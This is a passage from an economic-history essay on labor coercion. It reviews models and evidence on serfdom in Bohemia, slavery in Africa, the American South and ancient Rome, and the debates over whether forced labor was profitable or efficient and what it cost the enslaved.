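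The economist Michael Chwe had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using a model in which the employer can punish the worker but cannot make refusal worse. The worker always gets her outside option, and coercion typically makes the arrangement more efficient because motivating her with the threat of punishment costs the employer little. Acemoglu and Wolitzky tested their own result against a version of this idea, in which guns that stop a worker from running away after a bad harvest might help both sides by making the threat of punishment credible. They found that coercion still reduced total welfare, provided that guns did no more harm to a worker who ran after the harvest than to one who refused at the start.

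Whether coercion makes an economy more efficient therefore depends on whether threats mainly discipline people who freely agreed to work or mainly force people to agree. Serfdom is closer to the second case, since most serfs inherited their status and needed permission to leave. Some recent theories still claim that serfdom was useful because lords supplied things that markets did not, such as mills and credit. *Was Serfdom Good for the Economy?* checked these claims against the archives of a large Bohemian estate and found that serfdom there worked very differently from how the theories describe it.

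### When scarcity increases coercion

Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a whole economy by letting the price of output and workers' outside options change with the number of workers. A shortage of workers reduces output and raises its price. The employer then gains more from each success, so he demands more effort and uses more coercion. This effect is closest to Domar's argument. But the shortage also raises wages outside the coerced sector, which improves workers' outside options and reduces coercion, as Postan argued.

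A labor shortage increases coercion only if it raises the value of output more than it raises workers' outside option. Suppose a good harvest sells for 100 before a plague and the outside option is worth 20, a difference of 80. If the plague raises the price to 110 and the outside option to 40, the difference shrinks to 70 and employers use less force. If it raises the price to 115 and the outside option only to 25, the difference grows to 90 and employers use more force.

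Acemoglu and Wolitzky think western Europe after the Black Death resembled the case where the difference shrinks, because the plague greatly improved peasants' alternatives. They give two reasons why population decline could have had the opposite effect in eastern Europe. The decline coincided with strong western demand for eastern farm goods, which kept prices high. And the east had few towns, most of them weak, so a serf who ran away had fewer places to go.

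Flight was also risky because a runaway might end up with another coercive employer. If *γ* is the chance of that, *G* is the average amount of guns employers hold, and *ũ* is the wage outside the coerced sector, the outside option is

*ū* = *ũ* − [*γ* / (1 − *γ*)] × *G*

Suppose the wage outside coercion is 20 and the average employer holds 8 units of guns. Running away is worth 12 to a worker if half of all runaways end up with another coercive employer, and 18 if one in five does. Each employer's guns therefore make it easier for the others to coerce their workers, and towns weaken coercion by giving runaways somewhere else to go.

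Urbanization figures fit this account reasonably well. In 1750 about 7 percent of people in European societies that still had serfdom lived in towns of more than 5,000, compared with 17 percent in societies without it. The share ranged from 3.2 percent in Russia and the Austrian Habsburg lands to 39.5 percent in the Netherlands. Exceptions include Ireland, where there was no serfdom but only 6.8 percent of people lived in such towns, and the Balkans, where some serfdom remained but 14 percent did. The figures also date from four centuries after the plague, by which time serfdom itself could have kept towns small.

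Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as a plausible reading of the history, but they don't measure how much prices and outside options changed in each region, so the condition could fit either outcome after the fact. Brenner's argument also still applies, in a different form. Landlords' power enters the model through *η*, the cost of coercion, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky take as given, much as Domar took politics as given.

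### Buying force in advance

The basic model assumes that an employer buys guns after he has found a worker. But for some kinds of force, he has to spend money beforehand, for example to build a jail or set up a court, and he risks having nobody to use them on.

If *L* is the chance that an employer finds a worker, having to buy guns before finding one has the same effect as raising their cost from *η* to *η*/*L*. Guns effectively cost 1.25 times as much as in the basic model when four employers in five find workers, and 2.5 times as much if a plague reduces that to two in five. Scarcity therefore discourages coercion even if prices and outside options stay the same. Acemoglu and Wolitzky connect this with an earlier finding by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson that European colonizers were more likely to set up coercive institutions where the local population was dense.

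### Work that needs the worker's own investment

The model also predicts which jobs employers will fill by force. Suppose a worker can learn a skill before the employer decides how many guns to buy. If the skill mainly makes her more productive for him, he will demand more effort and use more coercion, leaving her worse off. She therefore has a reason not to learn it, and may even have one to sabotage his equipment. If the skill mainly improves her prospects elsewhere, learning it reduces the coercion she faces, so she learns more of it than a free worker would. But coercion encourages the employer to invest in whatever raises her output on his estate by more than it improves her alternatives.

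Coercion should therefore be common in jobs that need only effort and rarer in jobs where workers must build up skill for a particular employer. The historian Stefano Fenoaltea had already observed that masters used slaves mainly for work that needed effort and less often for work that needed care. He argued that it is psychologically difficult to make people careful by punishing them. One of his examples was that some galley fleets used free crews because a better arrangement of oars required skilled rowers.

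Bohemian landlords divided work in a similar way. According to Klein and colleagues, they used forced labor for unskilled tasks that were easy to monitor, and paid servants and laborers for tasks that needed more care or skill. The people they paid were often their own serfs, so the same landlord coerced and hired people from the same villages. This fits the model's prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that skilled work is harder to supervise.

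### The test on Bohemian villages

Comparisons between countries cannot easily isolate the effect of scarcity, because laws and politics differ as well. Klein and Ogilvie therefore compared villages within Bohemia, where all landlords were under the same laws. They used a tax register completed in 1757, which officials had checked and corrected in several stages. It recorded how much forced labor each village owed its landlord, with usable figures for 11,349 villages.

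About 84 percent of these villages owed forced labor. The average village had between 13 and 14 households and owed 27 days of human labor a week, or about two days per household. Many serfs also had to bring horses or oxen. Klein and Ogilvie converted the animals' work into days of human work, which brought the average to 321 days a week. They measured labor scarcity by land per household, which averaged about 9 hectares.

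Villages with more land per household owed more forced labor, after allowing for village size, location, nearby towns and differences between estates. In the three-quarters of villages that had less than 12 hectares per household, 10 percent more land per household was associated with 2 to 3.4 percent more days of human labor. For an average village, one additional hectare per household corresponded to less than one additional day a week from the whole village. When Klein and Ogilvie included animal labor, the effect was about three times as large. By that measure, 10 percent more land per household was associated with 5 to 10 percent more forced labor in 92 percent of villages.

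They think the effect was larger with animals because landlords had many uses for the animals, such as hauling grain to breweries and ore to ironworks, while serfs had few ways to earn money with them elsewhere. Animals were also harder to hide. If this is right, coercion responded most strongly to scarcity where the outside option was weakest, as the model predicts.

The effect faded as land per household grew, and above about 30 hectares, which only 1.3 percent of villages had, more land no longer meant more human forced labor. With so few people to work so much land, serfs needed most of their time to feed themselves. *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2018) points out that landlords recognized this limit and temporarily excused serfs in badly depopulated villages from forced labor after the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648.

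Enforcement costs also affected how much forced labor landlords took from these villages. In very small villages, forced labor rose less than in proportion to the number of households. At about 15 households it rose slightly more than in proportion, and in large villages the increase slowed again. Klein and Ogilvie argue that a landlord had to send someone to enforce his demands however small the village was, so a tiny village was barely worth the trouble, while in a large village it was harder to notice who was shirking.

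### Towns, and what the data cannot separate

Being near a town did almost nothing to protect Bohemian serfs. Klein and Ogilvie found no reliable effect on forced labor for most types of town. Where they did find an effect, it was small and the opposite of what Postan argued, with slightly more coercion near larger towns.

This could mean that towns had no influence, or that they had two large influences that cancelled out, since a town could give serfs work and also give landlords a market. Klein and Ogilvie prefer the first explanation because Bohemian towns were so small. Prague had about 60,000 people and Cheb 7,000 or 8,000, but every other town had fewer than 5,000. Most towns stood on landlords' estates and came under their authority. Many also used their legal privileges to stop villagers from competing with them in crafts and trade. Western towns were larger, and the Bohemian data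 contain almost nothing comparable, so these results don't show that towns in general offer serfs no help.

The main result is similarly limited because it gives only the net effect of scarcity. It shows that the pressure toward coercion outweighed any pressure against it, but not how large either was. Klein and Ogilvie also acknowledge that scarcity in one village could hardly change the wages its serfs might earn elsewhere. The comparison therefore holds roughly constant the outside wages that Postan thought had freed the peasants. Differences between villages in a single year can't show what happens when a plague empties farms across a whole country and raises wages everywhere at once. To separate the two pressures, researchers need cases where prices or workers' alternatives changed independently, as they did in Britain's industries and sugar colonies.

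In the 2021 version, Klein and colleagues no longer based their test on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, because the data needed to compare countries in that way have not survived. In their own model, a landlord uses both forced and hired labor. More land per household makes serfs more productive on their own farms, which raises the wage they require and gives them more reason to evade forced labor. Both kinds of labor become more expensive, and theory alone does not determine which the landlord will use more. Using data on 11,336 villages, they again found more coercion where land was more abundant.

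Heavy forced labor probably did not drive people away and leave more land for the rest, because village charters had fixed the size of farms, often centuries earlier, and serfs needed permission to move. But Klein and colleagues accept that something else might explain part of the pattern. For example, landlords in villages with a lot of land might have run businesses that needed more unskilled work.

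A household's legal rank depended on the size of its holding and determined how much labor it owed, and only the highest rank had to bring animals. Villages with larger farms may therefore have owed more labor because landlords charged more for more land, even if they gave no thought to scarcity. This could also partly explain why the effect was larger for labor with animals.

### Slavery and population density elsewhere

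Many historians of Africa explain precolonial slavery there much as Domar explained serfdom, by the abundance of land. Fenske (2012) tested this idea in *Does land abundance explain African institutions?*, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2013. He used a sample of 1,205 pre-industrial societies around the world and had information on slavery for 1,040 of them.

Fenske found that slavery was most common at intermediate population densities and rarer at both extremes. If scarcity of labor were enough to produce slavery, it should have been most common where population was thinnest. Domar's theory can explain why slavery was rare in crowded societies, where free workers were cheap, but not why it was rare in the emptiest ones. Preparing to use force may not have been worth the cost where there were few people to use it on, which would fit the version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model in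 which employers buy guns in advance.

Fenske warned against reading too much into the pattern, because the same geography shaped both population and institutions. Even within continents, for instance, slavery was more common in places that were hotter, were more rugged or had more malaria. Estimates of past population are also largely guesswork, and the Atlantic slave trade had already affected African societies before the observers he relied on described them. An earlier draft stated more firmly that scarce labor shaped African institutions, though even there his model explained differences between regions and not within them. By July 2012 he had concluded that the results did not give "unqualified support" to any one theory.

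*Land abundance and economic institutions*, Fenske's study of the Egba of Nigeria, used colonial court records to examine the period before 1914. The Egba relied on forced and dependent labor and had loosely defined rights to land, as the theory predicts where land is plentiful. They also used labor as security for loans. Not everyone who was short of workers held slaves, and those who did had better opportunities to acquire them.

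## The American South, where slavery paid the owners and cost the enslaved more

In 1860 slaveholders in the American South held about 4 million people, roughly a third of the region's population, and made most of them work on farms. They bought, sold and hired out workers in an active market, and some kept careful accounts. Economists can therefore estimate how much a captive worker earned for the owner, which they could not do directly from the Russian figures. Large plantations in the South also seem to have produced more per worker than free farms did, which is hard to reconcile with Adam Smith's claim that forced work costs more than free work.

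### Whether slavery paid

For much of the early twentieth century, scholars assumed that slavery had become a bad investment by the 1850s. Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, traces this view to a 1905 article by the historian Ulrich Phillips, a racist who defended slavery as a civilizing institution. Phillips noticed that the price of slaves had climbed steeply after 1845 and inferred that planters were paying more for enslaved workers than those workers could earn for them. He thought planters kept slavery for social control, which, like the pride Smith described, is a motive other than money.

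Alfred Conrad and John Meyer tested the claim in *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South* (1958). They treated the purchase of a person as a capital investment. For a man, they estimated the value of the cotton he would produce each year and subtracted spending on food, clothing, medical care, taxes and supervision. For a woman, they added the value of the children she would bear, whom the owner could sell or keep. They then calculated the yearly return on the money invested for a range of plausible prices and soils.

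| Investment | Estimated yearly return |
|---|---|
| Man, typical land | 4.5–6.5% |
| Man, somewhat better land | up to 8% |
| Man, best land along the Mississippi | over 10% |
| Woman | 7–8% |
| Other American investments | 6–8% or below |

Other researchers repeated the calculation with new data. One of them, Edward Saraydar, put the return on enslaved men at 1.5 percent or less, but Sutch and other critics rejected his figures. Sutch's best guess for the South as a whole is now 6 to 8 percent.

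The price of a slave is a better measure of what owners gained from holding people than the rate of return, because the price adjusts to what the slave earns for the owner and so keeps the return near normal. Suppose an owner can take $30 a year from a worker beyond the cost of upkeep. At a 7 percent return, a buyer will pay about $430 for that worker. If cotton slumps and the owner can take only $15, the price falls to about $215, and the next buyer still earns 7 percent. As long as a worker produced more than the cost of upkeep and enforcement, the price stayed above zero and slavery could continue, which is why economists came to think it would not have died out on its own.

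High prices for enslaved people also gave owners a reason to keep them alive. Hornbeck and Logan quote a slaveholder who said in 1849 that a farmer could once wear out one person and buy another, but that prices had since risen too high for this to make sense. They compare this restraint to the care an owner takes of a mule that might break down. The restraint protected people only in proportion to their sale price. Young children were worth little to an owner for years, and enslaved infants died at twice the national rate. The economic historian Robert Fogel once described the treatment of pregnant women as good, but later concluded that masters had overworked them so badly that infant deaths reached extraordinary levels.

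### The claim that slave farms were more productive

Slavery could have been profitable simply because owners paid so little. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Fogel and Stanley Engerman made the stronger claim that slave farms also produced more than free farms from the same resources. They had begun the project in 1968 expecting to measure how much less efficient slave farms were.

Their yardstick was an index of total factor productivity, which divides output by a weighted combination of labor (*L*), land (*T*) and capital (*K*), such as tools and animals:

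*A* = *Q* / (*L*<sup>0.58</sup> *T*<sup>0.25</sup> *K*<sup>0.17</sup>)

Here *Q* is the value of the farm's output. Each exponent is the share of output that its input would earn in a competitive market. A farm that doubles all its inputs and doubles its output keeps the same index. If one farm's index is 1.35 times another's, the first farm produces 35 percent more from the same people, land and equipment.

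Using figures for 1860, Fogel and Engerman calculated that southern agriculture was about 35 percent more efficient than northern agriculture, and that within the South, slave farms were 28 percent more efficient than free ones. Nearly all of the advantage was on farms with more than about fifteen slaves, which were large enough to use the gang system, in which the owner divided field hands into groups, gave each group one simple task and made everyone keep pace. In a planting gang, for example, one person opened the hole, the next dropped the seed and a third covered it. In *Without Consent or Contract* (1989), Fogel estimated that a gang worker produced as much in about 35 minutes as a free farmer did in an hour.

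Fogel and Engerman gave much of the credit to rewards and good management. Weiss's review essay on *Time on the Cross* reports that critics found little direct evidence of such rewards and said the two had largely inferred them from the results. The book's most notorious figure, an average of 0.7 whippings per worker per year, came from the records of a single plantation. The historian Herbert Gutman rechecked those records and found that Fogel and Engerman had miscounted the whippings, the workers and the length of time covered. He calculated that someone on the plantation was whipped every four or five days. Everyone else would have known, so the threat affected far more people than the average alone would indicate.

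### What the index measured

The index compares output with inputs, but it does not identify the cause of any difference. An article in The New York Review of Books pointed out that Evsey Domar, the economist who explained Russian serfdom by scarce labor, devised this form of the index and cautiously called it the "Residual". It reflects everything the input measures leave out, which in this case included effort.

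Fogel and Engerman measured labor by the number of workers, adjusted for age and sex. If an overseer forces a hundred people to work a third harder, the extra harvest therefore counts as higher efficiency, even though it took more work to produce. David and Temin (1974), in *Slavery*, made this one of their main objections. They also argued that *Time on the Cross* had overlooked "the economic essence of slavery", which was that slaves could not choose how to work or what to consume. Fogel and Engerman replied that plantation slaves worked no more hours in a year than northern farmers did, but accepted that gang workers worked much harder in each hour. This largely concedes the objection, because it means the plantations produced more by extracting more work from people rather than by finding a better way to turn work into cotton.

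Another objection, from Gavin Wright, was that the index depended on a single harvest. The 1860 census recorded an exceptionally large cotton crop, at a time when world demand for cotton was strong. Large slave farms devoted a larger share of their land to cotton than small free farms, which grew their own food first so that a bad year in the cotton market would not leave the family hungry. A good year for cotton would therefore make slave farms look more efficient even if they were no better run.

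Suppose two equally good farms each earn $100 in a normal year, whatever they plant. One plants three-quarters of its land in cotton and the other a quarter. In a year when cotton earns 40 percent more than usual, the first farm makes $130 and the second $110. The first farm then appears 18 percent more efficient on the index, only because it planted more cotton.

Fogel and Engerman could answer that small slave farms also grew cotton but had little of the gang farms' advantage. Comparing farms within the South also removes some of the problem, since they all had the same season. Even so, Wright's objection is a good reason to think the true gap was smaller than the published one. It also suggests that slavery benefited planters in another way, by letting them buy more workers to pick cotton. A free family could grow only as much as its own members could pick, since hired hands were hard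 to find where they could get their own land.

Sutch objected mainly to the book's account of how slaves lived. He tried to replicate its findings on their food, housing and health, and found so many errors of calculation and citation that he judged the book a failure. He and Roger Ransom also disputed Fogel and Engerman's claim that a typical field hand received about 90 percent of what he produced over his lifetime. Ransom and Sutch put the share at about half.

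The efficiency finding has held up better than the rest of the book. According to a leading textbook that Weiss quotes, the measurement appears robust, but many scholars are still unsure how to interpret it. In a 1995 survey, only 28 percent of economists and 35 percent of historians in the Economic History Association disagreed that slave agriculture was efficient compared with free labor, though some of those who agreed attached conditions.

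Smith's premise that slaves do as little as they can therefore seems wrong for gang labor in cotton. Planting, hoeing and picking were simple tasks that an overseer could watch, and he could easily measure picking by weighing the day's cotton. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model and Fenoaltea's argument about effort and care both imply that force should work best in jobs like these.

### Better seed or harder driving

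The average amount of cotton a slave picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, according to the records of 142 plantations that Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode collected for *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (2008).

The historian Edward Baptist argued in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014) that planters had achieved this by torture. On his account, an overseer set each picker a quota, weighed the cotton every evening and whipped anyone who fell short. Once people met the quota, the overseer raised it, so they had to keep finding ways to pick faster. There is testimony that some planters worked like this. Henry Bibb, who escaped from slavery, described an owner who offered prizes for the most cotton picked, noted how much each person could pick at full speed, and later punished those who picked less. The same ratchet effect made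 Russian serfs hold back, but this owner used prizes to trick people into showing how much they could pick.

Olmstead and Rhode think better cotton plants were the main cause of the rise in picking rates. Early in the nineteenth century, planters in the Mississippi Valley got seed from Mexico and bred new varieties from it. The new plants had larger bolls that opened wide, so a picker could pull out more cotton with each movement. The timing and location of the gains fit this explanation. Picking rates rose where planters adopted the new upland varieties. They rose little on the Sea Islands off Georgia and South Carolina, where planters grew a different species of cotton but had just as much power over their slaves.

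Better seed explains the rise in picking over time more convincingly than violence does. Planters were already whipping people in 1801, so violence could explain a fourfold rise only if it had become much more effective every decade. But Olmstead and Rhode's evidence doesn't show that violence was unimportant at any given date. Better plants raised the amount a person could pick, and planters used force to make people pick close to that amount. A free picker would have benefited from the same seed, so the rise in output isn't evidence that slavery itself was a productive technology.

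Hornbeck and Logan point out that in a slave economy, an invention like the cotton gin, which separates the fibers from the seeds, can make things worse overall. The gin made it profitable for planters to use more slaves. If each additional slave bears costs greater than the value of the cotton they produce, growing more cotton increases the total loss.

### The cost that owners did not pay

Hornbeck and Logan build on that last point. They accept that slavery made people produce more, and they estimate what the extra production cost the enslaved.

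Their model has a slave sector and a free sector. A slaveholder adds workers until the last one produces only as much as he or she costs the owner each year, *r*, which includes upkeep and the yearly cost of the purchase price. An employer of free workers hires until the last one produces only as much as the wage, *w*. The wage also covers the cost of the work to a free worker, whereas the cost to a slave, *c*, can be much higher than *r*.

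When one person moves from the slave sector to the free sector, output changes by *w* − *r*. The cost of labor changes by *w* − *c*. The change in aggregate surplus is the first minus the second:

(*w* − *r*) − (*w* − *c*) = *c* − *r*

The wage cancels out, so the gain depends only on how far the cost to the slave exceeds the cost to the owner, and not on how much the freed person produces.

Suppose *r* is 100, of which 20 goes to upkeep and 80 to the owner. The cost to the enslaved person is 250. Once free, this person chooses easier work that produces and pays 60.

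| | Enslaved | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 60 |
| Cost borne by the worker | 250 | 60 |
| Aggregate surplus | −150 | 0 |
| What the owner takes | 80 | 0 |
| What the worker receives | 20 | 60 |
| Worker's position after all costs | −230 | 0 |

Output falls by 40, but aggregate surplus rises by 150, because the worker gains 230 and the owner loses 80. Neither the size of the harvest nor the owner's accounts would show the worker's gain. That gain is nearly three times the owner's loss, but most of it is relief from suffering rather than cash, which is one reason so few enslaved people could buy their freedom.

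For the real South, Hornbeck and Logan estimate *r* at $60 a year per enslaved person, including children. About half of this paid for upkeep, and the owner kept the rest. They estimate *c* in several ways and multiply the difference between *c* and *r* by 4 million people.

| Basis for the yearly cost to an enslaved person | *c* | Gain as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay needed for gang work | $100 | 3.8% |
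| The same, plus payment for control of time outside work | $180 | 12% |
| Value of life at 100 times yearly income | $280 | 21% |
| Value of life at 150 times yearly income | $420 | 35% |
| Value of life at 200 times yearly income | $560 | 48% |
| Value of life at 150 times average US income | $1,365 | 125% |

Their headline range runs from the first row to the fourth, so emancipation was worth the same as a 4 to 35 percent rise in the productivity of the whole American economy. At that era's pace of technical progress, such a rise would have taken 7 to 60 years.

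The lowest estimate is based on choices freedpeople made after the war. Some landowners considered paying about two and a half times the ordinary rate for gang work, and freedpeople mostly still refused it. If $40 a year was the normal income from free farming in the South, gang work cost them more than $100 a year. The evidence is fairly good, but the estimate has two weaknesses. First, freedpeople had reason to doubt that a former owner would pay at all, so some of the premium may reflect the risk of being cheated. One Tennessee planter promised two men a share of the crop, then gave them nothing and ordered them off his land. Second, the estimate is sensitive to *r*. Average slave prices in 1860 were nearer $750 than the $430 that Hornbeck and Logan's figures imply. At $750, *r* would be about $82 and the lowest estimate would fall below 2 percent of GDP. Hornbeck and Logan attribute the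 higher price to expectations that slaves would become still more valuable as cotton planting spread west.

The higher estimates use the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous work. Someone who accepts an additional 1 percent risk of death each year for extra pay of 150 percent of their annual salary values their life at 150 times that salary. For an annual income of $40, this gives $6,000. Hornbeck and Logan take 7 percent of that sum, $420, as the cost of each year in slavery.

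This step produces most of the range. It treats a life in slavery as a life wholly lost to the person living it, and spreads the loss over the years at the going rate of interest. Hornbeck and Logan argue that many enslaved people would have risked death to be free, and cite former slaves who wrote or told interviewers as much. They don't claim that most would rather have died than live as slaves. But no one observed how much risk enslaved people as a whole would have accepted, and the multiple of 150 comes from research on free people. The 35 percent figure is best read as the result of a deliberate assumption about how bad slavery was. It is more certain that the gain was positive, since that only requires *c* to be greater than *r*, and the cost of gang labor alone was probably enough to make it so.

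By the $420 estimate, owners kept only 7 percent of the cost they imposed on the enslaved. Another 7 percent went back to the enslaved as upkeep, and the remaining 86 percent benefited nobody. Slavery would have been efficient by that estimate only if owners had extracted so much that the average slave sold for about $5,600.

### What freedom of movement would have added

Hornbeck and Logan value a freed person's work at what free southern farms earned. In *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (2025), Allen, Chen and Naidu ask what would have happened if freed people could also have changed jobs and moved anywhere in the country.

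Researchers combined the complete 1860 censuses of free people and of slaves to estimate how many free and enslaved people worked in farming, manufacturing and services in every county. Free workers tended to avoid places where malaria thrived, while slaveholders concentrated slaves there. The ratio of slaves to free workers was also higher in counties farther from the North, where escape was harder. Few slaves worked outside agriculture, perhaps because owners found it hard to control them in skilled trades. James Hammond, a leading South Carolina slaveholder, complained that a slave who became a mechanic was "more than half-freed".

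Allen and colleagues used the payrolls of US Army forts, which employed free workers and hired slaves from their owners, to estimate how much owners took. For the same job at the same fort, the army paid an owner about 18 percent less than it paid a free worker. The fort normally fed and housed the slave, and where free workers received rations too, the gap disappeared. Allen and colleagues therefore interpret the 18 percent as the slave's upkeep. The owner took the other 82 percent of the worker's marginal product.

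Frederick Douglass's experience was similar. As a hired caulker in the Baltimore shipyards, he earned up to $9 a week and valued his board at $2.50. His owner took nearly all the rest and occasionally gave him back six cents as encouragement. But very few workers at the forts were farmhands, so the 82 percent may not hold for cotton plantations.

In Allen and colleagues' model, a slave's share of the market wage also determines how strongly workers respond to pay. The share is *φ*/(1 + *φ*), where *φ* is the percentage by which people work more when their pay rises by 1 percent, so a share of 18 percent implies that *φ* is about 0.22. People with so low a *φ* have strong preferences about how much they work, so it would take a very large payment to compensate them for being forced to work more. The results depend on *φ*, but Allen and colleagues report that the gains to slaves remain large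 for other reasonable values.

They then remove slavery from the model one part at a time. The welfare column below shows what an owner would have had to pay to make a slave equally well off, as a multiple of the slave's actual upkeep.

| Change | Welfare of the enslaved | US GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery as it was | 1.0 | $292 |
| People choose how much to work | 4.6 | $289 |
| They also keep what they earn | 8.3 | $310 |
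| They also choose their job and place, within the South | 9.9 | $301 |
| They can also move North | 12.9 | $318 |

The first source of loss was overwork, and ending it alone is worth a 361 percent rise in pay. Letting people keep their earnings adds another 81 percent, and letting them choose their work and where they do it adds a further 55 percent. Together, the three changes compound to 1,192 percent. Allen and colleagues regard this as a minimum because it leaves out violence and humiliation unconnected with work.

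The table also separates two effects of freedom on output. When people can choose how much to work but still lose their earnings to the owner, they work less and GDP falls by about 1 percent. When they can also keep their earnings, they work more than in the first case, and GDP rises to 6.5 percent above its level under slavery. Smith was right that people respond to owning what they produce, but slaveholders had forced enslaved people to do about 37 percent more work than they would have chosen at full pay.

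With complete freedom, GDP rises by 9.1 percent. Southern agriculture shrinks by 29 percent as people leave the cotton counties, while northern agriculture grows by 24 percent. Manufacturing grows by about 27 percent nationally and services by 21 percent.

This seems to conflict with Hornbeck and Logan, who calculate that output falls. The results differ mostly because of where freed people go. If they have to stay in the South, GDP rises by only about 3.4 percent, so nearly two-thirds of the 9.1 percent gain depends on moves to the North, where workers were more productive. In the model, 69 percent of freed people move north. Far fewer did so in the years after the Civil War, when poverty, family ties, violence and laws restricting Black workers kept most of them in the South. The 9.1 percent figure therefore assumes a freedom that former slaves did not receive. Allen and colleagues' forecast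 of where Black workers would go fits the 1870 census only after they allow for where those workers had lived in 1860.

Agricultural output in the former slave states was about a third lower in 1880 than in 1860. The war caused much destruction, but Ransom and Sutch attribute the decline mainly to Black families working less. Men reduced their hours by 15 to 20 percent. Women reduced theirs by 40 to 55 percent, partly to care for their own homes and children, which slaveholders had seldom let them do.

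### Who stood to lose

Both studies find that free labor was better for the economy as a whole but worse for slaveholders. Allen and colleagues find that complete emancipation wipes out slaveholders' profits. Hornbeck and Logan estimate that owners lose about $30 a year for each person freed, or $120 million in all, close to 3 percent of national GDP. Owners stood to lose far more in wealth. At average prices of $430 to $750, the 4 million enslaved people had a market value of $1.7 billion to $3 billion, when the whole country produced about $4.2 billion a year.

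In Allen and colleagues' model, emancipation hurts free workers as well as slaveholders. Free workers become 0.7 percent worse off because freed people compete with them for jobs in the places where they prefer to live. A white laborer who owned no slaves therefore had a small material reason to oppose emancipation, although the model leaves out any other effects slavery had on him.

In the model, if slaves could have decided how much to work, while owners still assigned their jobs and kept 82 percent of the proceeds, slaveholders as a group would have lost only about 2 percent of their profits. The slaves' welfare would have more than quadrupled. An owner interested only in profit would still have refused, because he would have lost money and he suffered none of the harm from overwork.

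Using their $420 estimate, Hornbeck and Logan calculate that a tax equal to the cost owners did not pay would have come to $360 a year for each slave, six times what the slave produced. Hardly any owner could have afforded to keep slaves under such a tax. Southern governments instead paid part of the cost of enforcing slavery, by supplying most of the patrols that caught runaways.

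## Ancient Rome and the Soviet camps, where masters also used rewards

An overseer could weigh a day's cotton, which helps explain why force worked so well in American gang labor. Other work is harder to check. A vineyard owner may not find out for a year or more whether his workers pruned carefully. Roman slaveholders and Soviet labor camp officials had nearly complete power over their workers, but both still offered money, privileges and earlier freedom for good work.

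### Why threats spoil careful work

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, Fenoaltea (1984) turned his observation about effort and care into a model. Output depends on how hard and how carefully people work. A master can supervise them and threaten them with pain, or offer ordinary rewards, such as money or the prospect of freedom.

Threats make people work harder, because an overseer can see whether someone is digging, but they also tend to make people less careful. Fenoaltea also drew on psychological research suggesting that fear and anger help people exert themselves physically but make them worse at tasks that need thought. And a worker who hates the master may damage tools, animals or plants when nobody is looking. A master who offers rewards gives up part of the output, but the worker then has a reason to use good judgment on the master's behalf.

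Suppose threats get 10 units of effort and 4 of care from a worker, while rewards get 7 of effort and 9 of care. In a quarry, where a unit of effort is worth 8 and a unit of care is worth 2, threats yield 88 and rewards yield 74. In a vineyard, where effort is worth 2 and care is worth 8, threats yield 52 and rewards yield 86. The vineyard owner does better with rewards if they cost him less than 34 more than overseers would. This result depends on care being hard to observe, and cheap machine surveillance might make it easier to observe.

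Mining fits the model fairly well. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced workers carried and ground the ore while free men did the skilled cutting at the seam. The gold mines of the Chocó in Colombia seem to be an exception, because slave miners there often gained their freedom. Fenoaltea replies that their work required more care than strength, because they took the gold from loose surface deposits. That may be right, but he had no independent measure of how much care a job needed, so the masters' behavior could have influenced his judgment of the work.

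His comparison of plantations is stronger because it uses prices. An ordinary Roman slave cost about 2,000 sesterces and could tend about five *iugera* of established vines, a little over a hectare. Planting and improving that much land cost about 10,000 sesterces, so an angry slave could ruin vines worth several times his own price. In the American South, the property that a careless or malicious worker could damage was worth only about $200 per slave, an eighth of the price of a prime field hand.

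Columella, who wrote a Roman farming manual in the first century AD, gave advice consistent with these figures. He disapproved of farming with chain gangs and wanted an overseer who could manage men without cruelty. He recommended keeping slaves in the infirmary even when they were only pretending to be ill. Fenoaltea suggests that owners may have brought in outside gangs to dig trenches for new vines because they would have lost their own slaves' good will by driving them that hard.

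### Why masters punish people with poor alternatives

Whether an employer punishes workers or pays them also depends on the workers' alternatives. *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (Chwe 1990) showed that threatening pain can be rational, and that employers inflict it on workers whose alternatives are bad.

The earlier example of guns and wages shows why. An employer without guns has to pay the worker 40 after a good harvest, because she works hard only if a good harvest leaves her 40 better off than a bad one. He gains nothing by beating her after a bad harvest, because she would refuse the job unless he raised her pay to make up for it. If her best alternative is worth only 5 instead of 20, he can pay her 25 after a good harvest and inflict harm worth 15 after a bad one. She still accepts, and his average wage bill falls from 30 to 18.75.

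Chwe used this reasoning to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child laborers but not adults. A slave's alternatives are about as bad as possible, so by the same logic masters should have relied heavily on punishment. Fenoaltea's model gives a reason they sometimes paid slaves instead.

### Money and freedom in Rome

Roman law allowed a slave to hold a fund called a *peculium*, which he could use to trade or save. Legally the fund belonged to the master, just as a son's belonged to his father while the son was under his father's authority.

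Some slaves managed their masters' businesses. Roman law generally did not let one free person act as another's legal representative, so an owner had a reason to keep his agent enslaved. Fenoaltea notes that these agents were less likely to gain their freedom than other slaves who worked for rewards. A master could therefore trust a slave and pay him well without intending to free him.

Still, many Roman masters freed slaves. *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* (Temin 2001) argues that frequent manumission, the release of slaves by their owners, gave slaves a reason to cooperate. One estimate, based on revenue from a tax on manumission, is that Roman owners freed about 16,000 people a year between 81 and 49 BC, or 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the 3 to 4 million slaves. The American rate in the 1850s was about 0.06 percent a year. The Roman figure is uncertain, and Fenoaltea thinks it may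 be far too low.

Rome and the American South also differed in law and in attitudes to race, so the gap in the rates at which slaves were freed is little evidence about the effect of their work. Comparing occupations within each society is more informative. Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and Information* (2013) found that in both Rome and the Atlantic world, slaves were more likely to be freed if they did jobs where the master knew much less than they did about how well the work was going. Part of this pattern may have other causes, since domestic servants and craftsmen knew their masters personally, and craftsmen had more chances to earn cash.

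Roman owners often freed domestic slaves on condition that they continue to serve, so masters did not always lose a worker through manumission. The freed person gained legal standing and protection from the punishments that applied only to slaves.

### Why owners did not sell freedom to every slave

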